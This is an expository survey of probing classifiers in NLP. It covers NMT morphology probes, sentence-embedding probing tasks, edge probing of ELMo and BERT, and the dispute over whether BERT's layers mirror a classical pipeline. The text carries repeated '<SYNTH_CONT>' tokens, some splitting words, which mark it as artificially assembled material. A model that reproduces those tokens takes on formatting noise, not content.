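Parts of words, such as endings that mark plural or case, also carry grammatical information. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, studied how translation systems represent this information in Arabic, German, French and Czech, whose word forms vary more than those of English. They trained two-layer LSTM systems with 500 units per layer on translated TED talks, froze them and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech or its full grammatical description, of which Arabic had 1,969.

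Their probe was an MLP with one hidden layer. They argued that a nonlinear classifier should be able to extract useful information from a good representation. They report in a footnote that a linear classifier scored lower but followed similar trends. This gives some support to their rankings of encoders and layers, but they give no figures for the linear classifier, and Belinkov later described such reports as "somewhat anecdotal". Two probes can also produce the same ranking because both rely on the same shortcut, such as recognizing individual words.

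The system's input representation had the largest effect. Some systems learned one vector per word, and others built the vector from the word's letters. For Arabic translated into English, part-of-speech accuracy was 89.6% with whole words and 95.4% with letters. In the Arabic–Hebrew system, the advantage of using letters was 37.6 points for words that did not occur in training. For example, a letter-based system can detect the Arabic definite article, the prefix *Al-*, on a noun that did not occur in training.

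Most of the labels in these tests came from automatic taggers, so the scores partly measure agreement with those taggers. On hand-labeled Arabic from a different collection of texts, the two figures were 80.3% and 93.7%.

The probes predicted parts of speech most accurately from the first layer. In German, accuracy was 91.1% on the word vectors, 93.6% after the first layer and 93.5% after the second. In French, it was 92.1%, 95.1% and 94.6%. Adding the second layer still improved the translations, by 1.1 BLEU points from Arabic into Hebrew. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that lower layers deal more with word structure and higher ones with meaning. That fits Shi and colleagues' findings, but the differences between the layers are small.

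The paper states that the first layer was best in every case, but for letter-based Czech it reports 79.1% for the first layer and 80.6% for the second. The main results list 79.1% for the second layer of the same system, so someone probably swapped the two numbers.

Unlike Shi and colleagues, they used attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder use the encoder's state at every source word. When they removed it, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 89.6% to 74.1% in the Arabic encoder, but only from 86.7% to 85.5% in an Arabic decoder. This is probably because attention makes the encoder's state at each word directly useful for translation. Without it, the decoder receives only the final state, and earlier states affect the translation only through the information they pass on. Shi and colleagues might also have had higher word-level scores with attention.

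### Does the target language matter?

Belinkov and colleagues found that a translation system learns less about the morphology of its source language when it translates into a language with rich morphology. They trained systems on the same Arabic sentences with English, German or Hebrew translations. Probe accuracy was highest on the encoder trained with English, followed by German and then Hebrew, although Hebrew morphology is the most like Arabic. With German as the source, accuracy was 93.5% when the system translated into English and 92.7% when it translated into Arabic.

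English may be easier to translate into, so that the whole system learns better. To test this, Belinkov and colleagues trained autoencoders, which reproduced their input almost perfectly but gave the worst representations for tagging (the German one scored 89.3%). Good output therefore does not guarantee that a probe will do well, as Shi and colleagues also found. The test does not show whether the small differences between target languages come from the languages themselves or from the quality of the translations.

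Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, found that the target language made hardly any difference. They trained translation systems from English into five other languages, and an English autoencoder, on about 11 million sentences from United Nations documents. MLP probes on the top layer of each encoder predicted a word's part of speech and the labels of the three levels of phrases above it. On the phrase labels, the five translation encoders differed by less than two percentage points, and the autoencoder was again the weakest.

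Chang and Rafferty compared every score with that of a list giving each word's most common label. The same list set the ceiling in Köhn's experiments, but here it serves as a minimum, because an encoder that has processed the preceding words should do better. The translation encoders clearly beat the list on phrase labels, but all of them fell slightly below it on parts of speech. The top of four layers may be poorly suited to parts of speech, but the result shows that a respectable tagging score can come from word identity, without any information about grammar in context. In Belinkov and colleagues' experiments, the gain of two or three points from the German and French word vectors to the first layer is better evidence of such information than the tagging scores themselves.

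### Who introduced probing

Several groups introduced probing classifiers between September 2015 and November 2016. Köhn published a paper in September 2015, as did Gupta and colleagues, and Belinkov calls the two papers "perhaps the first studies" that fit the framework. In August 2016, Adi, Kermany and colleagues applied the method to vectors for whole sentences in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. Alain and Bengio posted their paper on image classifiers that October, and Shi and colleagues presented theirs in November. Hewitt and Liang credit three 2016 papers with independently introducing linear probes for the intermediate layers of deep networks. These are the papers by Shi and colleagues, by Alain and Bengio, and by Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, who worked on sentence meaning. Belinkov also describes the work in vision as concurrent.

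The papers' references support the view that probing started separately in language research. Shi and colleagues cite none of the other early probing papers. Alain and Bengio's survey of related work mentions no probing of language models, even in the 2018 version. Belinkov and colleagues (2017) cite Köhn, Adi and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues, but not Alain and Bengio. However, probing in vision began before 2016, given the 2013 experiments of Zeiler and Fergus.

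Later language research did draw on Alain and Bengio. Köhn had already used linear classifiers, as had Shi and colleagues, but Alain and Bengio gave a general argument for them. Hewitt and Liang cite Alain and Bengio among the advocates of simple probes, as does Belinkov. Their practice of placing a probe at every layer and plotting the scores by depth also became standard for language models, which soon had a dozen or more layers instead of two.

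Alain and Bengio asked how well each layer separates the classes that the network itself is learning to predict. They mentioned that probes could use other labels, but they tested only the network's own. Language researchers mostly used other labels from the beginning, such as parts of speech, which translation systems are not trained to name. This weakens the case for linear probes. A linear probe for an image classifier's own classes has the same form as the network's last layer, but a translation system has no such output for parts of speech and may use them in a nonlinear form.

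Hewitt and Liang also rejected the comparison with thermometers. They instead compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

The method has several names because researchers came to it from different starting points. Adi and colleagues used "auxiliary prediction tasks", such as predicting a sentence's length from its vector, only to learn about the vector. The name is easy to confuse with Inception's auxiliary head, which is not a probe. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used the term "diagnostic classifiers". They began with hypotheses about how a network solves nested arithmetic problems, worked out what its state should contain at each step under each hypothesis, and trained classifiers to check. Hewitt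 and Liang treat "diagnostic classification" as another name for probing, but the term originally meant probing in which the researcher has a theory of the computation before choosing the labels.

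## Sentence vectors: length, word content and word order

Shi and colleagues probed final encoder states, which are sentence vectors, or sentence embeddings. These vectors have a fixed size but represent sentences of any length. The simplest way to make one is to average the vectors of the words in the sentence, which discards their order. Another is to train an autoencoder and keep only its encoder. As with word vectors, researchers had mostly judged these methods by how well the vectors worked in larger tasks. Adi and colleagues instead tested three properties that any sequence has: its length, the items in it and their order.

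### Three prediction tasks

Adi and colleagues compared averaged word2vec vectors with LSTM autoencoder vectors, in sizes from 100 to 1,000 dimensions. They trained both encoders on a million Wikipedia sentences. They then took 200,000 of those sentences, using 150,000 to train the probes and dividing the rest between tuning and testing. The encoders had therefore been trained on every test sentence. The researchers chose this overlap on purpose, to test each encoder on what were presumably its best vectors.

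In the length task, the probe predicted which of eight ranges a sentence's length fell in, from 5–8 words to 34–70 words. Always choosing the most common range gives 20.1% accuracy. The probe reached 82% to 87% on LSTM vectors with enough dimensions, and 45% to 65% on averaged vectors. The result for averaged vectors was surprising because dividing by the number of words would seem to remove information about length.

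In the word-content task, the probe received a sentence vector and a word vector side by side and predicted whether the word occurred in the sentence. One word from each sentence served as its positive example. If the negative example were a random word from the corpus, a probe could score well by memorizing which words tend to be positive, without using the sentence. Adi and colleagues found that probes tended to do this, so they chose each negative example from the words that served as positive examples for other sentences. The control may be incomplete, since a very common word could still be positive more often than negative.

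Averaged vectors with 100 or 300 dimensions did best on word content, by a wide margin. The LSTM vectors improved up to 750 dimensions but did worse at 1,000, even though the autoencoder kept getting better at reproducing its input. Adi and colleagues suggest that the largest decoder had become so good at producing likely English that it needed less information from the vector.

For word order, the probe received the sentence vector and two words from the sentence, and predicted which word came first. Its accuracy was 91% with the largest LSTM vectors and 70% with averaged vectors, against 50% for guessing. Averaging discards word order, so the 70% result also needs an explanation.

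### How an average can reveal sentence length

Adi and colleagues tested whether the length probe relied on words typical of long sentences by replacing every word with a random one from the vocabulary. Accuracy on the averaged vectors fell only slightly, so the probe did not depend mainly on particular words. They then found that the norm of the averaged vector, its distance from zero, falls as sentences get longer.

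This is what one would expect if word vectors point in all directions. Let *v*₁, …, *vₙ* be the vectors of the *n* words and *a* their average. Its squared norm is

‖*a*‖² = (1/*n*²) × Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *vᵢ* · *vⱼ*

where *vᵢ* · *vⱼ* is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If the vectors are independent and have a mean of zero, the products of different words cancel out on average. Only the *n* products of a word with itself remain, each with an average value of σ², the mean squared norm of a word vector. The expected squared norm is therefore

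*n*σ² / *n*² = σ² / *n*.

A 5-word sentence has an expected squared norm of σ²/5, and a 50-word sentence has one of σ²/50. The squared norms differ by a factor of 10, and the norms by a factor of about √10, or 3.2.

In this ideal case, the norm would measure sentence length fairly exactly. With 300 dimensions and normally distributed coordinates, the norm varies by about 4% among sentences of the same length, while going from 10 words to 11 lowers it by about 5%. An accuracy of 45% to 65% suggests that real word vectors fit the assumptions only roughly. For instance, they differ in norm, and the words in a sentence are not independent.

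### What a failed probe shows

Adi and colleagues reasoned that if they could not train a classifier to predict a property from a vector, the property was not encoded in the vector, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". The norm shows how much this conclusion depends on the classifier.

Suppose that among sentences of a given length, the sentence vectors *a* and −*a* are equally likely. A linear probe for length computes *w* · *a* + *b* and labels the sentence short if the result is positive and long otherwise. The results for *a* and −*a* add up to 2*b*. If *b* is positive, at least one of the two results is positive, so the probe mislabels at least half of the long sentences. If *b* is negative, it mislabels at least half of the short ones. With equal numbers of short and long sentences, its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 75%. For 5-word and 50-word sentences with normally distributed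 coordinates, the best possible linear probe is about 63% accurate, even though the norm of the vector separates the two groups almost perfectly.

An MLP probe can do much better. With one ReLU unit per coordinate, it can compute

ReLU(*a*₁) + ReLU(*a*₂) + … + ReLU(*a_d*)

which is the sum of the positive coordinates. This sum shrinks with length at the same rate as the norm, and the output layer only has to compare it with a few thresholds. According to the paper's appendix, Adi and colleagues used a probe of this type, with one hidden layer of ReLU units as wide as its input. A purely linear probe might have led them to conclude that averaged vectors hardly encode length.

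A linear probe would have failed at the word-content task for another reason. Given a sentence vector *s* and a word vector *v*, it can only add a score for the sentence to a score for the word. It would therefore rank words in the same order for every sentence, so it could not determine whether a sentence contains a given word. This failure would result from the form of the task and would not be evidence about what the vectors encode.

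Whether an encoding is useful also depends on the system that uses it. A linear classifier could use the norm if its square were added as an extra coordinate, just as adding the product of the two inputs makes XOR linearly separable. But researchers often compare sentence vectors by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them and ignores their norms.

In practice, linear probes can recover a good deal of information about sentence length from averaged vectors. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) averaged another kind of word vector, fastText, and trained probes to predict which of six length ranges a sentence fell into. A linear probe reached 54.8% accuracy and an MLP probe 66.6%, while always guessing the most common label would score 20%. The final period may help the linear probe. If it counts as a word, it makes up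 a fifth of the average in a 5-word sentence but only a twenty-eighth in a 28-word one, and a linear probe can use this difference because it computes a weighted sum of the vector's components.

The norm may also matter less than Adi and colleagues thought. They showed that it falls as sentences get longer, but this does not prove that their probe relied on it. *Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) separated the norm from the direction by replacing one with random values and leaving the other intact. It used averaged GloVe vectors, a third kind of word vector, and scored an MLP probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

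| What remained of the averaged vector | AUC for sentence length |
|---|---|
| Direction and norm | 0.948 |
| Direction only | 0.938 |
| Norm only | 0.548 |
| Neither | 0.500 |

The norm did carry information about length, but the direction carried nearly all of what the probe used. Averaging could encode length in the direction if the word vectors have a common component, because averaging preserves that component and shrinks everything else. The vectors of long sentences would then point in nearly the same direction, while those of short sentences would vary more. Replacing the words with random ones would not remove this effect, so Adi and colleagues' test does not rule it out. Klubička and Kelleher used only one MLP probe with default settings, and a different probe might extract more length information from the norm.

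A more recent experiment shows that a linear probe can fail completely to detect a property that is still present. In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) studied gender bias in BERT's word vectors, meaning that words such as *lipstick* lie closer to explicitly female words. They altered the vectors with a method designed to defeat linear classifiers, and a linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, which on its own would suggest that the bias was gone. Yet biased words still had similarly biased neighbors. The correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbors fell only from 0.638 to 0.601.

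### Word order and who did what

The probe's 70% accuracy on word order for averaged vectors came mostly from regularities in English that it had learned from its training data. The probe received both words as input, and some words usually come before others, as *the* comes before a noun. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and trained the probe on the two words alone, accuracy fell by only about three percentage points for the averaged vectors, but by much more for the LSTM vectors.

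Adi and colleagues also shuffled the words in every sentence and encoded the results. With the averaged vectors, accuracy on word order dropped to 50%, as expected when neither the vector nor English word order gives any clue. With the LSTM vectors, accuracy stayed about the same on all three tasks, although the encoder had trained only on normal sentences. The LSTM's decoder reproduced the shuffled sentences poorly, with its BLEU score falling from 32.5 to 8.2. They conclude that the encoder encodes sequences in general and that most of the knowledge specific to English is in the decoder, which researchers discard.

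This doesn't hold for every encoder. The Skip-Thought encoder learns by predicting the sentences before and after the one it encodes. Shuffling lowered its accuracy from 82.1% to 68.2% on length and from 81.1% to 76.5% on word order, so it seems to rely more on normal English.

In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, which appeared the same month as Adi and colleagues' paper, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) proposed a way to stop a probe from relying on individual words. They built positive and negative examples from the same words, such as "the professor recommended the student" and "the student recommended the professor". A probe can tell these sentences apart only if their vectors encode who did what.

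As a first test, they trained logistic regressions on 1,000 sentences and tested them on 500. The probes were 100% accurate at detecting whether a sentence contained the word *school*, both on Skip-Thought vectors and on two kinds of averaged vectors. When every sentence contained *school* and the probe had to decide whether the school performed the action or underwent it, accuracy was 91.2% on Skip-Thought vectors and 48.0% and 48.6% on the averaged vectors.

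Here the probe fails because the information is missing. The two sentences about the professor have exactly the same average, so no probe could tell them apart. This follows from how averaging works, and the failed probe only confirms it. Skip-Thought's success is harder to interpret because, as Ettinger and colleagues note, simple word-order cues could solve the task in sentences this short.

### Ten probing tasks

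Conneau and colleagues turned these separate experiments into a standard set of tests. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences of 5 to 28 words, from a collection of books. The probe receives only the sentence vector. In the word-content task, it must decide which one of 1,000 words the sentence contains, so a linear probe can attempt it.

Conneau and colleagues sorted the tasks into surface, syntactic and semantic groups. Sentence length and word content need only surface information. The syntactic tasks are to detect two swapped neighboring words, predict the depth of the parse tree, and name the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree. The last of these comes from Shi and colleagues. The semantic tasks are to identify the tense of the main verb, tell whether the subject and the object are singular or plural, spot a noun or verb that has replaced the original,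 and recognize when two clauses have changed places. They admit that the line between syntax and meaning is somewhat arbitrary.

They trained each of three encoder designs on seven tasks: translation into French, German and Finnish, copying, parsing, predicting the next sentence, and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither). They also tested each design with random weights. The table gives MLP probe scores, except for word content, where a linear probe did better. The last two encoders are LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions and keep each unit's highest value over the whole sentence.

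| Task | Most common label | Averaged word vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained on English–French | Human bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Swapped words | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Top phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
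| Tense | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Replaced word | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Reversed clauses | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

On most tasks, training added less than one would guess from the raw scores. For tense, it added 0.3 points to the untrained network's 89.2%. "Untrained" is a little misleading because the random weights processed fastText vectors, which were themselves trained. The network's design also helps with some tasks. Keeping each unit's highest value probably reveals length directly, because the highest of 28 values tends to be greater than the highest of 5. An untrained LSTM that kept only its last state got just 36.7% on length.

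For tree depth, top phrases, tense and number, the human bound measures the quality of the labels, so scores can exceed it. An automatic parser produced the labels, and one of the researchers checked 200 sentences per task. With so few sentences, the 85% bound for tense has a margin of error of about five points either way. The encoder trained to produce parse trees reached 95.1% on subject number, above the bound of 88%. It had learned from the same parser, so Conneau and colleagues conclude that it had also learned the parser's errors.

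They kept the words that carry the tense or number from appearing in both the training and test data, so that probes could not memorize them. They say it isn't clear whether Shi and colleagues had done this. Even with this precaution, averaged vectors scored 89.1% on tense, because the verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense. The main verb had the sentence's most common tense in 95.2% of the test sentences, so a probe can do well without finding the main verb.

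The results on the replaced-word task are the most puzzling. The untrained LSTM scored as well as the trained one, and it judged 83% of sentences to be altered in a sample where about half were. A simple classifier that looked only at which words occurred got 38.0%. Because the task is a two-way choice, reversing that classifier's answers would make it right 62% of the time, so the words do carry some information. Conneau and colleagues, however, take a similar result for word pairs as confirmation that superficial cues do not reveal the answer. The below-chance score may come from the rule that no replacement word appears as a replacement in both training and test data, since a word that is out of place in training would then mostly be in its proper place in testing.

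Linear probes came close to MLP probes on most tasks. For the English–French encoder in the table, the MLP probe beat the linear probe by more than three points only on tree depth (51.7% against 45.7%), replaced words and reversed clauses. For averaged vectors, its largest lead was nearly 12 points, on sentence length.

The autoencoders did very well on length but poorly on word content, where the probe scored between 17% and 23%. This is odd because they were trained to reproduce every word. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the vectors do store the words, but in a complex way that their MLP could not easily read. This is a more careful interpretation of a probe's failure than the one Adi and colleagues started from.

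### Probing scores and practical tasks

Conneau and colleagues also compared the probing scores of more than 40 kinds of sentence vector with their results on practical tasks, such as classifying reviews and judging how similar two sentences are. Word content was the only probing task that correlated positively with every practical task, and sentence length correlated negatively with most of them. Accuracy at predicting length also fell as the translation encoders trained, which may mean that the encoders lose this surface information while learning more useful features.

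High probing scores did not guarantee good results on practical tasks. The English–French encoder in the table beat an encoder of the same design, trained on natural language inference, in nine of the ten probing tasks. The exception was word content, where it scored 58.3% against 87.3%. But the inference encoder did better on eight of eleven practical tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews, where it scored 83.5% against 77.7%. It had an advantage on two or three of those tasks because they closely resemble its training task.

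The correlations don't show that any system used these properties, because encoders that preserve words well may differ from others in many ways. In the slides for their conference talk, Conneau and colleagues asked whether the practical tasks might be the wrong ones for judging sentence vectors, given that knowing which words a sentence contains helps so much with them.

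## BERT's layers: which layer yields which linguistic property

Around 2018, researchers turned from sentence vectors to models that give a word a different vector in each sentence, so *put* can have one vector in the past tense and another in the present. ELMo is a language model with two LSTM layers, which process the sentence in both directions, on top of a layer that builds each word's vector from its letters. It learned from about 800 million words of news text. BERT is a transformer, a network in which every layer uses attention to update each word's vector with information from all the other words. It learned to predict missing words and whether one sentence follows another. It has a 12-layer version (BERT-base) and a 24-layer version (BERT-large).

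### Edge probing

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) put eight linguistic tasks into a single format called edge probing. The probe receives one or two marked spans (stretches of neighboring words) and predicts a label for the span or for the relation between the two. For example, given the spans *pushed* and *Mary* in *Mary pushed John*, the probe should label Mary as the one who pushed.

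The probe combines the vectors within each span into one, using learned attention weights, and passes the result through an MLP. It receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from those vectors.

The main baseline is the same probe on the model's input vectors, which represent words or parts of words without context. The table gives F1 scores for this baseline and for the full model, first for ELMo and then for BERT-large.

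| Task | What the probe predicts | ELMo: without → with context | BERT-large: without → with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The tag of a word | 90.4 → 96.7 | 88.1 → 96.9 |
| Constituents | The type of a phrase, such as noun phrase | 69.1 → 84.6 | 69.0 → 87.0 |
| Dependencies | A word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on | 80.4 → 93.9 | 80.2 → 95.4 |
| Named entities | Whether a name is a person, a place and so on | 92.0 → 95.6 | 91.8 → 96.5 |
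| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | 74.1 → 90.1 | 76.5 → 92.3 |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 75.3 → 84.0 | 75.7 → 91.4 |
| Coreference, hard pronouns | The same, where grammar does not settle it | 54.3 → 53.5 | 53.0 → 61.4 |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | Details of a role, such as whether the pusher is aware of pushing | 80.1 → 84.8 | 79.6 → 85.8 |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | The same | 82.1 → 83.1 | 81.6 → 84.1 |
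| Relations | How two things are related, such as cause and effect | 55.7 → 77.8 | 56.2 → 82.4 |

Context raised named-entity scores only slightly because the baseline was already high. A probe that receives only the word *Disney* can already label it an organization, but ELMo still removed 44% of the baseline's errors. Proto-role scores had more room to improve but rose by only 1 to 6 points. ELMo did not help with the hard pronouns, and BERT-large's gain on them has a margin of error of about six points.

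The largest gains came on relations, a task designed to require an understanding of meaning, but a single word elsewhere in the sentence, such as *caused*, often reveals the answer. When Tenney and colleagues gave the baseline probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, it closed more than 70% of the gap to ELMo.

They conclude that context improves these vectors mainly on syntax and less on meaning. This conclusion fits ELMo better than BERT-large, which gained about as much on ordinary coreference (15.7 points) as on dependencies (15.2).

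Two further baselines tested where ELMo's advantage came from. With random weights above its input layer, ELMo still beat the baseline without context, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's improvement. The other baseline let the probe combine each input vector with its neighbors. One neighbor on each side closed 72% of the gap to ELMo, and two closed 79%. This shows that a few neighboring words are enough for much of the test, but not that ELMo's vectors hold only local information, since the probe learned from the labels how to combine the neighbors. Dependencies between distant words provide better evidence of long-range information. ELMo's score fell by only 7 points as the distance grew from none to eight words, while the probes limited to neighbors got much worse.

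### Linear probes on single layers

An MLP probe may compute part of a linguistic property itself. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used linear probes instead, on every layer of six models, across seventeen tasks. On the ten scores comparable with earlier work, the best layers of BERT-large averaged 85.1, while GloVe vectors, which ignore context, averaged 59.9. The best specialized systems without pretrained contextual vectors averaged 83.4, so a weighted sum of BERT's activations could match systems tuned for a single task.

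Linear probes also clearly failed on some tasks. A linear probe on ELMo scored only 29.4 at finding grammatical errors, while an MLP probe scored 47.5. A third probe, which ran an LSTM over the sentence's vectors before its linear output, had slightly fewer parameters than the MLP and scored 48.9. The word's own vector therefore seems to hold most of the useful information in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

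On the task of naming the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree, the linear probe scored 67.5, the MLP 78.8 and the LSTM 85.0. Extra capacity does not explain the LSTM's lead over the MLP, so some of the information needed was probably in the vectors of other words.

Liu and colleagues also found that the best layer for probing depended on the model's architecture. In LSTM models such as ELMo, the first layer was consistently best, and the layers above it were more specialized for the task the model had trained on. Hewitt and Liang later reexamined this comparison between layers using control tasks. In transformers, the middle layers did best, without the steady improvement toward the last layer that Alain and Bengio had reported for image classifiers.

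### The pipeline claim

Many older language-processing systems worked as a pipeline. One program tagged the parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified names, semantic roles and coreference. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order, using the edge-probing tasks and two measures of depth.

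For the first measure, the probe receives a weighted mix of all the layers,

*h* = γ × (*s*₀*h*₀ + *s*₁*h*₁ + … + *s_L h_L*)

where *h_l* is a word's vector at layer *l*, layer 0 is the input layer, and γ is a scaling constant. The weights *s_l* are positive and add up to 1, and the probe learns them separately for each task. Their center of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

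center of gravity = Σ *l* × *s_l*.

For the second measure, the researchers trained a series of probes. The first received only layer 0, the next a mix of layers 0 and 1, and so on. Let *G_l* be the gain in score from adding layer *l* to the layers below it. Then

expected layer = Σ *l* × *G_l* / Σ *G_l*

where both sums start at layer 1.

The reported order was the traditional one of parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles, then coreference. The two measures put the tasks at quite different depths. In BERT-large, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. The measures can differ because the expected layer depends on where a property first becomes readable. Later layers that only preserve the property add nothing to the score, but their mixing weights can still be large if the property is easier to read there. Part-of-speech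 tagging also starts with a large advantage, since in the edge-probing tests of Tenney and colleagues the probe scored 88.1 on BERT-large's input vectors alone.

Very different profiles can have the same average. Suppose a model has three layers above its input, and a probe's cumulative scores for three properties are as follows.

| | Layer 0 | Up to layer 1 | Up to layer 2 | Up to layer 3 | Expected layer |
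|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property A | 70 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 2 |
| Property B | 70 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 2 |
| Property C | 70 | 90 | 90 | 80 | −1 |

Property A gains all of its 20 points at layer 2, so its expected layer is (2 × 20)/20 = 2. Property B gains 10 points each at layers 1 and 3, so its expected layer is also (1 × 10 + 3 × 10)/20 = 2, although layer 2 contributes nothing. Adding a layer can also lower the score, for instance because the probe overfits. Property C gains 20 points at layer 1 and loses 10 at layer 3, so its expected layer is (1 × 20 − 3 × 10)/10 = −1, which is below the input.

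Tenney, Das and Pavlick also reported how far each profile departs from an even spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This does distinguish the first two properties, since it is log₂ 3 (1.58 bits) for A and log₂ 1.5 (0.58 bits) for B.

Individual sentences can depart from this order even if it holds on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the entity probe first labeled Toronto a place and switched to an organization (the team) only in layers 3 to 7. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role probe had identified Toronto as what he "smoked", so the role was readable before the correct entity type. The researchers suggest that BERT uses higher-level information to revise lower-level decisions. The timing is consistent with that, but probes cannot show that one decision caused the other.

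### How firm is the order?

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the measurements with seven tasks on BERT-base but disputed the interpretation. They suspected that the expected layer depends on context length, the distance from the first word of the marked spans to the last. A grammatical relation between distant words may take more layers to work out than one between neighbors, and the mix of lengths differs between the tasks' datasets.

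The order of dependencies and named entities depended on the mixture of lengths. Within every length range, dependencies had a lower expected layer than names. But long dependencies (nine words or more) had a higher expected layer than short names (three to five words). For example, if dependencies had an expected layer of 2 when short and 5 when long, and names had 3 and 6, names would come later at either length, but long dependencies (5) would still come later than short names (3).

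Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by choosing the mixture of lengths separately for each task. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so the measurements still exclude about 96% of the possible rankings. Some pairs of tasks changed places even when both had the same mixture of lengths, which is a more serious problem than the number of rankings.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, checked the published figures with statistical tests. The expected layer correlated strongly with the pipeline order (*r* = 0.933), but the center of gravity correlated only weakly (*r* = 0.319, which could easily be chance with eight tasks). The evidence for the pipeline therefore depends on which measure one uses.

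They also found that the gains for every task peaked in the first four layers, and in the first layer for six of the eight tasks. The gains for the more semantic tasks are spread more evenly across the layers, and this alone raises their expected layer. The expected layer is 1 if all of the gain comes at layer 1, but 12.5 if the gain is spread evenly over 24 layers. According to Niu and colleagues, the data fit equally well with a model in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers.

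They also object that layer numbers give only an order, so averaging them is a statistical fallacy. This seems too strong, since layer numbers also count steps of computation, though those steps may not all contribute equally.

They also tested a well-known claim by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, who had applied the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues to BERT-base in 2019 and placed surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The two surface tasks did peak early, at layers 3 and 4. All three syntactic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9, but so did four of the five semantic tasks. On tense, one of those four, the scores at layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points, so picking a best layer for it means little.

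Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, which learns how much weight to give each layer and each word in a sentence. They trained it from 20 random starting points. Across these runs, the rank correlation between a task's most heavily weighted layer and its supposed level was 0.503, but it fell to 0.134 without the surface tasks. The most heavily weighted word was more stable than the most heavily weighted layer. The tense probe, for example, gave most weight to the verb at every layer. There is thus fairly good evidence for surface information in the lower layers, but the evidence that syntax comes before semantics is weak.

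### Test items that repeat the training data

Many test items also occur in the training data, which is a problem for the scores behind these profiles. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, searched 17 such datasets for items that a probe could answer from memory. For example, if *Google* is always labeled an organization in the training data, the probe only needs to recognize the word. They report that a probe could answer from memory 98% of the part-of-speech items in the collection that Tenney and colleagues used, 71% of its named entities and 37% of its coreference pairs, but only 3% of the relations.

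The figure for parts of speech looks too high for the definition, which requires an item to have had only one label in training, because many common English words can be more than one part of speech. Perhaps the count includes every item that occurred with the correct label at least once.

Probes often score nearly as well on untrained networks as on trained ones, and researchers had concluded that the probe must be learning the task by itself. In their main experiment, Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained linear and MLP probes on BERT, RoBERTa (a later model of the same design) and untrained copies of both. They then removed the test items that a probe could have memorized. On 11 of the 17 datasets, accuracy dropped more for the untrained networks than for the trained ones. For example, the accuracy of an MLP probe on semantic roles dropped by 5% for trained BERT and by 15% for untrained BERT.

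These drops are relative to the original accuracy, which exaggerates the contrast. A loss of 10 points is 11% of a score of 90 but 17% of a score of 60. This could explain the whole difference on constituents, where a linear probe lost 13% on BERT and 17% on the untrained network, but it is unlikely to explain all of the difference on semantic roles. The study therefore supports the view that repeated items help untrained networks look competitive. In the other six datasets, the untrained networks did not lose more than BERT, but four of these datasets had few repeated items to remove.

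Ray Choudhury and Kalra probed only the top layer, so they did not test whether the order of the tasks changes. The order might change because a probe can classify memorized items correctly at layer 0, and the expected layer is calculated only from gains above layer 0.

### Current language models

*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) probed the layers of ten models for 58 properties of words that psychologists have measured, mostly through ratings and reaction-time experiments. These include how early people learn a word and how concrete or pleasant it is. Five of the models are encoders like BERT. The other five are decoders, which predict the next word, and are far larger than BERT, with 14 to 32 billion parameters and up to 64 layers.

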